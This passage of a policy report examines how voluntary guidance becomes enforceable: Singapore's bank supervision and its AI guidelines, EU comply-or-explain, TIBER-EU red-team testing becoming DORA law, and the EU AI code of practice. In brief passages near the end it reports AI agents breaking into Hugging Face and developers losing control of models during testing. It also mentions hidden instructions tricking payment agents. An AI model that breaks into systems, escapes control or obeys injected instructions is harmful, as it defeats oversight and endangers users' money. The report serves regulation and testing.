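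Costs that fall on a few companies can make an agreement easier to enforce but also easier to oppose. A government can find and inspect three telecom operators much more easily than thousands of farmers, but three operators that each face a large bill can also organise, lobby and sue more easily. The North Sea governments found it comparatively easy to stop waste burning at sea, which involved only a few ships and had alternatives on land.

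Precise targets and published reviews are the easiest features for ministers to add to a regional text. For AI in Southeast Asia, they would be starting almost from nothing, since the ASEAN Guide sets no target or deadline and the new AI Safety Network has no duty to report which governments have acted. A useful first target would be one that outsiders could count, such as the number of members that require a test before a hospital or public agency uses an AI system. A review could then show ministers which step had failed, for example if seven members had the power to require such a test but only two had used it.

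## Guidance that a financial supervisor checks

A government may need a new law to make shops or employers test their AI systems. In finance it usually has the power already, because banks need a licence to operate. A public authority called a supervisor grants these licences and inspects the firms that hold them. In Singapore, the supervisor is the central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS).

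MAS issues both binding notices and non-binding guidelines. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, a law firm's guide, explains that a bank commits an offence if it contravenes a notice, but faces no criminal or civil penalty for ignoring a guideline. On paper, then, a guideline is soft law, just like AI Verify. In practice a bank has several reasons to follow it:

1. MAS publishes what it expects of banks.
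2. Its inspectors compare a bank's practices with those expectations.
3. If the bank falls short, MAS may rate it as riskier.
4. MAS can then tell the bank to correct the weakness, hold more capital or stop some of its activities.

Capital is money from shareholders and past profits that a bank keeps to absorb losses. Banking law gives the supervisor the power to demand more of it, so the guideline is backed by binding law even though breaching it is not in itself an offence. A bank also can't leave supervision without giving up its licence, whereas a company can stop using a voluntary toolkit.

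Supervision, like a law, makes a bank more likely to join a testing framework and to act on the results. It does less for the two steps in between, because an inspector may know no more than the bank about what the right test would be.

### Extra capital and a six-month pause at DBS

MAS used these powers against DBS, Singapore's largest bank, after a series of outages unrelated to AI. In November 2021 many customers could not use the bank's digital services for about 40 hours. MAS multiplied by 1.5 the figure that sets how much capital DBS must hold against operational failures, rather than fining the bank, as Euromoney's *DBS receives public rebuke and capital hit over digital outages* points out. The Star's *Singapore cenbank imposes additional capital requirement on DBS* (2022) puts the extra capital at about S$930 million.

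After two more disruptions, MAS raised the multiplier to 1.8 in May 2023, according to The Star's *Singapore's central bank imposes additional capital requirement of RM5.35bil on DBS Bank* (2023). Fintech News Singapore's *DBS faces 6 months freeze on IT changes, new ventures* puts the total additional capital at about S$1.6 billion. DBS still owned this money, but could not pay it out to shareholders or use it to support new lending. If capital costs a bank 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, holding S$1.6 billion as capital costs an extra S$80 million a year, and unlike a single fine, this cost continues until the supervisor is satisfied.

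After another outage in October 2023, MAS barred DBS from acquiring new businesses or making non-essential changes to its IT systems for six months from November. If DBS had planned to launch a new chatbot that winter, it would probably have had to wait. DBS (2024) says the pause helped it prioritise gaps in its technology, including how it managed changes and recovered from failures. MAS let the restriction end on 30 April 2024 but kept the multiplier at 1.8 (Ang, 2024, *DBS may resume non-essential banking activities but higher capital buffer stays*).

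However, DBS had broken more than guidance. Business Today's *S'pore Regulator Bars DBS For 6 Months From New Business Acquisitions* (2023) describes a limit of four hours of unscheduled downtime for a critical service in any 12 months. The case shows that a supervisor can hold up a bank's releases without a fine, but not that MAS would do so over a guideline alone. Customers also noticed the outages at once, whereas a loan model that wrongly rejects some applicants can run for years without anyone outside the bank finding out.

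Supervisors generally keep their ratings and inspection findings confidential. Researchers therefore cannot see most of the pressure that supervisors apply, and they mainly see the cases that became public scandals.

### Comply or explain in the EU

In the EU, guidance for banks often has to go through national supervisors first. The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes guidelines so that supervisors in different countries treat banks the same way. Its "comply or explain" procedure requires following the guidance or stating publicly why not.

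The 2010 regulation that founded the European Banking Authority (EBA) requires national supervisors and banks to "make every effort" to comply with the EBA's guidelines. Within two months of a guideline's publication, each national supervisor must tell the EBA whether it complies or intends to comply. A supervisor that refuses must give its reasons. The EBA publishes the refusal and may publish the reasons. Banks have to report their compliance only if the guideline requires it.

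The guideline is soft law, but it comes with a legally binding duty to answer. This makes it very different from the ASEAN Guide, which a government can ignore without telling anyone.

In 2016, British supervisors used the right to refuse. EU law capped bankers' bonuses at 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. The EBA's guidelines applied the cap to every bank, while the UK had exempted smaller ones. The supervisors said they would follow all the guidelines except this part, and explained that they considered the exemption proportionate. The EBA could publicise the refusal, but the procedure gave it no power to overrule them.

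When a supervisor does comply, banks evidently expect consequences. After the French supervisor announced that it would follow EBA guidelines on how banks design and sell retail products, the French Banking Federation went to court, which it would have had little reason to do if its members could safely disregard the guidelines. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the guidelines had no binding legal effect and that the EBA had been entitled to issue them.

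The EBA publishes tables of the supervisors' answers, but many "complies" entries would be weak evidence of changed conduct, because each is only the supervisor's statement about itself. A supervisor can also comply sincerely but have too few inspectors to check its banks. Sometimes the EU makes guidance mandatory by turning it into law, as it did with TIBER-EU, a voluntary attack test for banks.

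### The Vienna Initiative

During the financial crisis of 2008–09, banks kept a promise even though they faced no penalty for breaking it. Western European banks owned much of the banking system in central and eastern Europe, and governments feared they would withdraw their money. Under the Vienna Initiative, which began in January 2009, parent banks signed letters promising to maintain their lending exposure and support their local subsidiaries. The letters covered Bosnia and Herzegovina, Hungary, Latvia, Romania and Serbia.

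Each bank's best choice depended on what the others did. Suppose a bank loses €100 million if every bank stays, and €200 million if it leaves. If it stays while the others leave, the economy collapses and it loses €500 million. The bank is therefore better off staying only if it expects the others to stay. A public promise by all the large banks could convince each of them that the others would.

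In *Taming the Herd?* (2015), De Haas, Korniyenko and colleagues tested whether the promise worked. Using data on 1,294 banks in the region, they compared credit growth at domestic banks, foreign-owned banks whose parents had signed, and foreign-owned banks whose parents had not. Both domestic and foreign-owned banks cut credit sharply, but those whose parents had signed were relatively stable lenders.

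A bank could have kept its promise in Romania by withdrawing faster from a country without a letter, such as Bulgaria. De Haas and colleagues looked for this and found no evidence, which makes it less likely that the initiative just shifted withdrawals to other countries.

Self-selection remains a problem because the signatories were mostly large groups with large investments in the region, and some would probably have stayed anyway. The promise also came with a lot of public money. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the EU and other lenders put together packages of about €20 billion each for Hungary and Romania. Three public development banks, including the World Bank, pledged another €24.5 billion for banks and businesses across the region. Several western governments were also supporting the parent banks at home.

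As a lender, the IMF had reason to press for the letters, because if the banks had left, its loans to these countries would in effect have paid for their departure. It could also track whether the banks' exposure was falling, so a bank that broke its word risked being caught by the institutions that were keeping its markets from failing.

In Vienna, a bank that expected the others to stay had little to gain by leaving. An AI developer that breaks a shared promise to delay risky models, however, can win customers even when every other developer keeps it. Without the banks' common interest, or comparable public money, a similar letter from AI developers would probably be much weaker.

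### Singapore's and Indonesia's guidance on AI

MAS began in 2018 by working with the financial industry on principles covering fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. In mid-2024 it reviewed how selected banks managed their AI models. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes the good practices it saw.

Most of the banks kept an inventory of where they used AI and which uses they had approved. They also used independent checks or peer reviews before deployment, depending on the risk. Generative AI was at an early stage, and banks were concentrating on tools for their own staff rather than products that dealt directly with customers.

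This caution came before MAS had written any AI guidelines specifically for inspectors to apply, so later guidelines can't have caused it. The review can't show how much of it came from MAS's existing supervision and how much from the banks' own fear of embarrassment. MAS chose the banks and set out to collect good practices, so the paper doesn't count faults or postponed launches.

In November 2025 MAS proposed formal guidelines, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* summarises. A bank would rate each use of AI by its impact, complexity and how far the bank relied on it. Riskier uses would need more testing, and the draft called for an independent review before deployment, monitoring afterwards and controls over later changes. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* predicted that firms would probably need "major compliance uplift exercises".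 Law firms sell help with such exercises, but the prediction suggests that Linklaters did not expect clients to treat the guidelines as optional.

In March 2026 MAS published a toolkit for managing AI risks that it had developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Their involvement should make the advice practical, though firms that help write a standard may prefer one they already meet.

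MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS mainly expects institutions to assign clear responsibility for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, control AI from outside suppliers, and scale their effort to the risk.

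The guidelines do not apply yet. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms should meet the first group of expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. The first group covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over an AI system's life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft included testing and independent review among the life-cycle controls, so the parts most likely to change a release seem to come last, two years after publication. MAS also plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance they need on AI agents.

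Indonesia's financial regulator, Otoritas Jasa Keuangan (OJK), published governance guidance on AI for banks in April 2025. It covers AI systems from planning to retirement, and under it banks should match their controls to the risk. The guidance sets no penalties of its own, but OJK licenses and inspects Indonesian banks and has a binding 2022 regulation on their information technology, which also covers outside suppliers. A bank that neglects the AI guidance may therefore also break that regulation.

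### A loan-scoring model from abroad

Suppose a Singapore bank wants to buy an American developer's model for predicting which applicants will fail to repay a loan. The developer holds no MAS licence that could be withdrawn, but MAS expects the bank to answer for the model. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) confirms that this responsibility includes AI that other companies develop or operate.

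The bank first enters the model in its inventory, along with the approved purpose and country. A manager who later wants to use it for business loans in Malaysia would need a new approval. The bank then rates the model's risk. A model that can deny people credit would probably get a high risk rating, especially if no employee reviews its decisions.

The bank then tests the model locally, because a model that works on American borrowers may do badly on Singaporean ones. Suppose the developer reports that the tenth of American loans the model scored as riskiest contained 60% of all defaults. The bank runs the model on 10,000 of its own past loans, of which 300 ended in default. If the model worked equally well in Singapore, the 1,000 loans with the worst scores would include 180 of those defaults. If they include only 105, the bank has found a serious weakness without seeing the model's code.

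The bank could then ask the developer to adapt the model, have employees make the final decisions, or cancel the purchase. The test is limited because the bank knows how its past customers repaid but can't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The bank keeps records of the test so that a reviewer or an MAS inspector can check them, and continues to watch the model after launch. One common measure of whether applicants have changed is the Population Stability Index, which MAS mentions in its 2024 paper:

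PSI = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If low earners made up 50% of applicants during testing and 70% a year later, the index is 0.2 × ln(1.4) − 0.2 × ln(0.6), or about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.1 should be investigated. The index measures only how much the mix of applicants has changed, so the bank still has to check whether the scores have become less accurate.

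Since the developer could replace the model after these tests, the bank also needs protection in its contract. In 2024 MAS found banks exploring clauses on performance guarantees, data protection and the right to audit a supplier. Some clauses would require a supplier to notify the bank, or get its agreement, before adding AI to an existing product. The bank would also want notice of any significant update to the loan model, with enough time to repeat its tests.

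The contract turns MAS's expectation of the bank into a legal duty for the developer. If the developer breaches that duty, the bank can sue or stop paying. Verdantix's *Singapore Authorities Consider Stepping Up AI Risk Oversight In The Financial Industry* interprets the draft guidelines as requiring firms to ask their suppliers for evidence of suitable controls. Baker McKenzie explains that MAS can also make a bank change an outsourcing arrangement it is dissatisfied with, find an alternative or bring the work back in-house.

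A developer that fixes its model to win a bank's contract has changed its product because of guidance from an authority that never licensed the developer. How likely this is depends on how much the developer and the bank need each other. A small company that earns 30% of its revenue from Singapore's banks will probably accept an audit. A developer of advanced AI with customers worldwide may offer only its standard terms, which the bank can accept or refuse.

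### Where the supervisor's reach ends

An employer could use very similar software to score job applicants. No financial supervisor would inspect it, even though a wrong score might keep someone from being hired. Authorities that license hospitals or airlines could copy MAS's method, but most employers, shops and websites need no licence that depends on how they manage technology.

Supervision also works poorly for products that developers sell directly to consumers. On 19 November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised people not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts. AsiaOne's *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (2026) reports that Chia said there were not enough safeguards to ensure that agents acted safely and followed their users' instructions. MAS can order a bank to add a safeguard to the bank's own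 agent, but it could only warn customers about agents they install themselves.

MAS does supervise the banks that agents connect to. CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026) reports that Singapore is developing a common protocol that would let banks verify an agent and the limits of its authority before it carries out a transaction. Developers that wanted their agents to make payments would then have a reason to meet the banks' conditions. An agent that logs in with the customer's password might still avoid the check, because the bank could mistake it for the customer.

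The hardest case for the bank is a developer that won't explain how it built its model. MAS reported in 2024 that suppliers may be reluctant to disclose their training data or algorithms, and that banks were responding with extra tests of their own. Those tests can show that a loan model ranks local borrowers badly, but they are much less likely to reveal a rare fault, or a bias that affects a group with few members among the bank's past customers.

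The bank can refuse to buy, but if the strongest models all come from equally secretive developers, it would have to do without them. MAS also warned that many institutions may come to rely on the same few underlying models. A fault in one of them could then affect several banks at once, and each bank would have tested the model separately, with its own customers' data and without the information that only the developer has.

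## How a voluntary attack test for banks became EU law

Before any EU law required it, European central banks designed a cybersecurity test that supervisors could ask banks to run. In the test, a bank hires attackers to break into its own systems. The EU later made the test compulsory for the most important financial firms. This is the closest precedent for turning a voluntary regional AI testing framework into law.

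The European Central Bank (ECB) published the test, called TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), in May 2018. Threat intelligence is information about who might attack a bank and how. An ordinary security test often looks for weaknesses in a single system. A TIBER-EU test covers the whole bank and shows whether a determined group could break in, for instance by tricking staff, and whether anyone would notice.

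### From two national schemes to a regional one

UK regulators had started a similar scheme, CBEST, in 2014; the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marks the scheme's tenth anniversary. The Dutch central bank published a guide called TIBER in 2017 for the institutions at the core of the country's payment system. As more countries planned their own schemes, a bank with branches in several countries risked having to take incompatible tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2018) was meant to prevent this.

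National authorities could choose whether to adopt the TIBER-EU framework. The ECB (2018) announced that authorities and firms would decide whether and when to test, but the framework also let an authority make the test mandatory for firms it supervised. Banks also find it hard to refuse an invitation from the authority that inspects them, so the number of tests is weak evidence of how many banks would have volunteered.

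By September 2024, 16 countries had adopted the framework and financial firms had undergone more than 100 tests, according to the ECB's *Adopting TIBER-EU will help fulfil DORA requirements* (2024). The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* now lists 20 countries, including Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are outside the EU.

One attraction was that authorities could accept one another's tests. The ECB gives the example of a firm headquartered in Germany that is also important to the Dutch and Belgian financial systems. The three authorities could run one test together, or the Dutch and Belgian authorities could rely on a test the German authority led. This worked only if the test met all of TIBER-EU's mandatory requirements, so a country could add to the common method but not weaken it.

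### A test from start to finish

Under the 2018 framework, a bank first chose a small team to manage the test. Nobody else at the bank, including the security staff, knew about the test, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. The team listed the bank's critical functions, such as processing payments, and set targets, called flags, for the attackers, such as gaining the ability to create a false transfer. The bank's board approved the scope, and a test manager from the authority had to agree to both the scope and the flags.

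The bank then hired one group of outside specialists to gather threat intelligence and another to carry out the attack. For about five weeks, the first group looked for information a criminal could use, such as leaked passwords, and worked out which criminals or foreign states were likely to target the bank. They used these findings to write realistic scenarios. The test manager commented on their report, and in some countries an intelligence agency could too. By contrast, a bank that uses one of Singapore's AI Starter Kits chooses for itself which risks to test for.

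The attack usually lasted 10 to 12 weeks and targeted the live systems that the bank's customers were using. The attackers updated the test manager at least once a week. If they got stuck, the bank could give them a "leg-up", such as access to its internal network, because real criminals can spend far longer on an attack. The bank could stop the test at any moment. Attacking live systems can crash them or destroy data, but the ECB reported in 2024 that there had been no noteworthy incidents since the framework's launch.

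Afterwards, the bank told its defenders about the test. They wrote an account of what they had seen and done, then went through the attack step by step with the attackers. This review could show, for example, that a monitoring system had raised an alarm and an employee had dismissed it.

Finally, the bank wrote a repair plan and agreed it with its supervisor. The authority received a summary of the results. The technical details of each weakness stayed with the bank, but the authority could ask to review them. The board and the hired specialists signed an attestation that they had followed the framework's requirements.

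As with AI Verify, there was no pass or fail. But the authority could refuse to recognise a test, for instance if the defenders had found out about it and manipulated the result, whereas a company that uses AI Verify badly faces no such check.

### What the attackers found

The ECB says the tests produced "concrete results" that helped to improve security, but it does not say how many weaknesses were found or fixed. It also has an interest in presenting its own framework as a success.

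The British scheme offers better evidence. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests, in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. A single break-in involves many steps, such as finding an employee's email address and then stealing a password, so 469 is not a count of serious faults. The summary also doesn't give the number of failed attempts.

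Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had not installed security updates. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets or shared folders, and some helpdesks did little to check callers' identities. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that such gaps persist even in some of the most heavily regulated institutions in the world.

The firms had also rated themselves on how well they gathered and used threat intelligence, and their scores exceeded their targets in every area. These ratings don't contradict the attack results, because they measured something narrower. But a firm can evidently do well on a questionnaire while its employees leave passwords where an attacker can find them. This is a reason for caution about AI Verify, which is mostly a checklist that firms complete themselves.

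It is less clear how much firms fixed as a result of the tests. The Bank of England warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying cause in place, and advises firms to check that a repair has reduced the risk. The Bank does not report how many weaknesses the 13 firms had repaired. British regulators keep finding the same kinds of basic gap, which could be because repairs don't last or because the group of firms changes from year to year.

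Most of the evidence stays confidential. Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023) notes that until 2023, UK regulators shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part. The published summaries still don't name any firm. This secrecy is justified because a list of a bank's unrepaired weaknesses would help criminals, but it also prevents outside researchers from comparing banks that took the test with banks that didn't.

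The authority, however, sees a summary of the results and the repair plan, so it can check later whether the bank did what it promised. In Singapore's Assurance Sandbox for AI, the deployer and the tester can keep the results from the authorities as well as the public. Singapore could copy TIBER-EU's disclosure to the authority without publishing any test scores.

### How the test became compulsory

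In December 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation on how financial firms must prepare for cyberattacks and IT failures. It has applied since 17 January 2025. DORA requires certain firms to carry out "threat-led penetration testing", which is essentially the same as a TIBER-EU test.

The legislators left the details to technical standards and required the drafters to follow TIBER-EU. The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets wrote the draft in agreement with the ECB, the institution behind that voluntary framework. The resulting binding rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), took effect on 8 July 2025.

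The duty covers, among others, clearing houses, large insurers, the banks that matter most to the financial system, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify a test. Authorities notify the firms that must take one. The ECB, which is the testing authority for the euro area's largest banks, issued a guide in November 2025 and said it would inform the banks it had selected, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Austria's financial supervisor does the same, according to FMA's *DORA*.

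The ECB updated TIBER-EU in early 2025 to match the new rules. The main differences between the original framework and the law are:

| | TIBER-EU in 2018 | EU law since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the test | Firms that a national authority invites or requires to | Firms that an authority designates, in every member state |
| How often | No fixed interval | At least every three years, unless the authority changes this |
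| Attack scenarios | More than one | At least three |
| Length of the attack | Usually 10–12 weeks | At least 12 weeks |
| Who attacks | Outside specialists only | Outside specialists only for the largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly. Other firms may use their own staff with approval, but must use outsiders at least every third time |
| Attackers and defenders try out further attacks together | Optional | Mandatory |
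| Repair plan | No firm deadline | Due 8 weeks after the authority accepts the test reports |
| Who vouches for the test | The firm's board and the specialists | The authority |
| If the firm breaks the rules | The test loses its recognition | The supervisor can take action |

Most of the changes made the test stricter. The repair plan must now give the root cause of each weakness, the proposed repair, the expected completion date and the people responsible. Designated firms must now take the test, and Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025) warns that firms that don't comply may face enforcement measures.

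However, the rule on who may carry out the test attacks became looser, except for the largest banks. In 2018 the ECB had insisted on outsiders because a bank's own testers get used to its systems and may overlook things. A likely reason for the change is that compulsory testing increases demand for a small number of qualified specialists. In exceptional circumstances, the regulation also lets a firm hire specialists who don't meet all the criteria, if it deals with the extra risk. An AI law that required outside testing might face the same shortage.

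The law did not add a passing mark. A bank complies even if the attackers captured every flag, as long as it ran the test properly and submitted an adequate repair plan. The supervisor can use its ordinary powers to make sure the bank carries out the plan. The regulation also encourages authorities not to let the people who manage a test supervise the same bank while the test is under way, because the bank might otherwise choose an easy target to avoid looking bad in front of its inspector.

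Copying a voluntary framework into law can leave small contradictions. NVISO, a company that sells these tests, notes in *What's new for TIBER-EU?* that the law requires scenarios to target every critical function in scope, while the ECB's updated framework doesn't require the shortlist of scenarios to target all of them. A bank that relied on the ECB's framework alone could misread its legal duty.

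There is little evidence yet on whether making the test compulsory leads banks to repair more. A bank has up to six months after its notification to submit the scope of the test. Gathering intelligence typically takes about four weeks and the attack at least twelve. The bank then has up to ten weeks for the replay and eight more for the repair plan. The total is about 60 weeks, not counting the time the authority needs for its approvals. A bank that received its notification in December 2025 and used all this time would not submit its repair plan until early 2027.

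It is also uncertain whether DORA would have included attack tests without TIBER-EU, although the framework clearly determined what the test looks like. At the least, TIBER-EU let legislators require a method that the ECB had published more than four years earlier.

### What Southeast Asia has and lacks

Several conditions made it easier for the EU to turn TIBER-EU into law, and AI testing in Southeast Asia meets only some of them.

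| Condition | TIBER-EU | AI testing in Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|
| An existing supervisor | Central banks and financial supervisors | Financial supervisors for banks and insurers, but no equivalent for most other deployers or for developers |
| A shared method | One framework with mandatory requirements | Singapore's toolkits, a general ASEAN guide and a proposed international standard |
| Trained staff | Test teams inside the authorities, and experienced testing companies | Five accredited testing companies in Singapore |
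| A legislature | The EU can bind all its members | National parliaments, but no regional one |
| Firms that cannot easily leave | Banks need a licence to operate | True of local banks, but not of foreign developers |

The lack of a regional legislature is the most obvious difference, but TIBER-EU spread for more than six years without a regional law. National authorities could already require banks to take the test. The law mainly brought in countries that had stayed out and gave firms across the EU the same duties. At least 11 of the EU's 27 members had not adopted the framework by September 2024.

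Southeast Asian governments could copy the earlier stages. For example, the financial supervisors of Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia could agree on one test for the AI that banks use, accept one another's results and each make the test compulsory under national law. A bank operating in all three countries would have a reason to support this, because it could take one test instead of three. Countries without a capable supervisor would probably stay out.

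A shared method may be harder to achieve for AI. In a bank test, everyone can see whether attackers created a false transfer, but testers may disagree about whether a chatbot's financial advice is misleading. An AI agent that can make payments is closer to the TIBER-EU case, because a tester can check whether a hidden instruction made it send money to the wrong account. A common compulsory test is therefore better suited to checking what agents can be tricked into doing than to assessing fairness or transparency in general.

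Authorities also need their own experts. EU law requires the authority to appoint a test manager and at least one alternate for every test, and they need enough expertise to challenge the attackers' proposals. Several national authorities planned to use their existing TIBER-EU teams. The ECB also runs a centre where the teams share lessons. Singapore's accreditation programme checks the competence of testing companies, but it doesn't train officials in Jakarta or Manila to judge those companies' work. ASEAN's new AI Safety Network could help officials learn to do this, as the ECB's centre helped national teams before DORA.

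The TIBER-EU timetable would not suit advanced AI. Banks replace their core systems slowly, so a test every three years can still be useful, but AI models can change much faster. In 2026, Anthropic released newer models about two months after Claude Mythos Preview. A 60-week test of an application built on such a model could end long after the developer had replaced the model. Supervisors would need shorter tests that banks repeat after each major change, and these would probably be less thorough.

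The last condition is the hardest to reproduce. A bank in Frankfurt cannot avoid DORA without giving up its business there, and a bank in Jakarta similarly depends on its licence. But the American developer of the model behind the bank's chatbot holds no such licence.

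## Voluntary AI codes with a law behind them

The European Union regulates AI developers directly, although they do not need a licence to release a model. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act gives few details of how to do this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published by the EU in July 2025, provides them. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign.

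The carmakers made their promise to avoid a law, whereas AI developers signed the code when the law already existed, so refusing to sign would not have exempted them from it.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text.

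### What a signatory must do before a release

A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will judge risk. For most risks, it defines measurable levels based on what a model can do and explains which it considers acceptable. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before the release. Within five business days of finishing, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on models.

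The developer then assesses the model and, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must use up-to-date tests and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. It must also leave a safety margin, because a test may not bring out everything a model can do.

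If the developer finds a risk unacceptable, it may not release the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. By the day of release, it must send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release the model and includes all the relevant test results. The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only favorable ones.

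A developer planning a release for 1 March 2027 would have to finish its framework by 15 February and send the report by 1 March. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days, until 22 March, for the full one. The public could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees all the results. The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

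After the release, the developer must let independent evaluators test the model free of charge, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. It must also report serious incidents, with a deadline that depends on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
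| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that takes two months to notice an incident can still meet the deadline.

The rule on releases closely resembles the Seoul commitments, and here too the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET argues that setting thresholds in advance matters because developers can't then loosen them just before a launch. A signatory can still revise its framework, but it has to record how and why, and show the AI Office. Under these rules, xAI could not have weakened its framework without explaining the change to a regulator.

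The public learns much less than the AI Office does. Signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports in limited circumstances. CSET criticises this because outsiders can't check the developers' reasoning.

### Who signed and what they gain

In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, complaining that the code set Europe "down the wrong path", according to TechInformed. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the list. TechInformed had counted more than 25 signatories soon after the code took effect, so the total seems to have fallen slightly.

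Signing the code makes it easier to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A developer that doesn't sign has to report what it does instead and explain how this meets its legal duties, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

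This works much like comply or explain, except that a poor explanation can lead to a fine. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but it must then prove its compliance in a more laborious way, whereas a company that leaves an ordinary voluntary framework has no further obligations under it.

Mistral's signing of the EU code suggests that the law behind it matters. The company signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework two years later. Under the EU code, it must write one and give it to the AI Office. Mistral may not have to publish the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has met this requirement.

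For most of the large developers, signing the code is by itself only weak evidence that it constrains them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had safety frameworks before the code existed, and Meta has one despite refusing to sign. Stronger evidence would be a developer delaying or changing a release because of poor results in its assessment under the code, but no signatory is publicly known to have done this.

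### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers applied from 2 August 2025, but the EU gave developers a year before enforcing them (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million.

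Detailed rules on model evaluations and fines followed on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer additional questions, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

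By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

On 9 October the Commission's panel of scientific experts held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. News emerged the same day that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. Under a purely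 voluntary code, the AI Office could only have asked again, but the law lets it fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers.

The inquiry may still face a legal obstacle. Lawyers told reporters that the Act exempts research, including tests a developer runs before release, which is when the break-ins happened. The code is broader because its signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic promised more than the law can require, and the code's commitments on pre-release testing are voluntary.

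Staffing is another limit. In July 2026 the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the Commission's AI safety unit. The enforcement reported by early December consisted of questions, with no fines or recalls.

### What the EU postponed

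In 2026 the EU delayed the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that these rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The duties on developers of general-purpose models kept their original dates, so the delay doesn't weaken the code directly.

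There is still a gap for deployers. Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool on a signatory's model. The model's developer must already check whether the model could help with cyberattacks, but the Act's duties to check the tool for unfair rejections won't apply until the end of 2027. Existing laws against discrimination still apply in the meantime.

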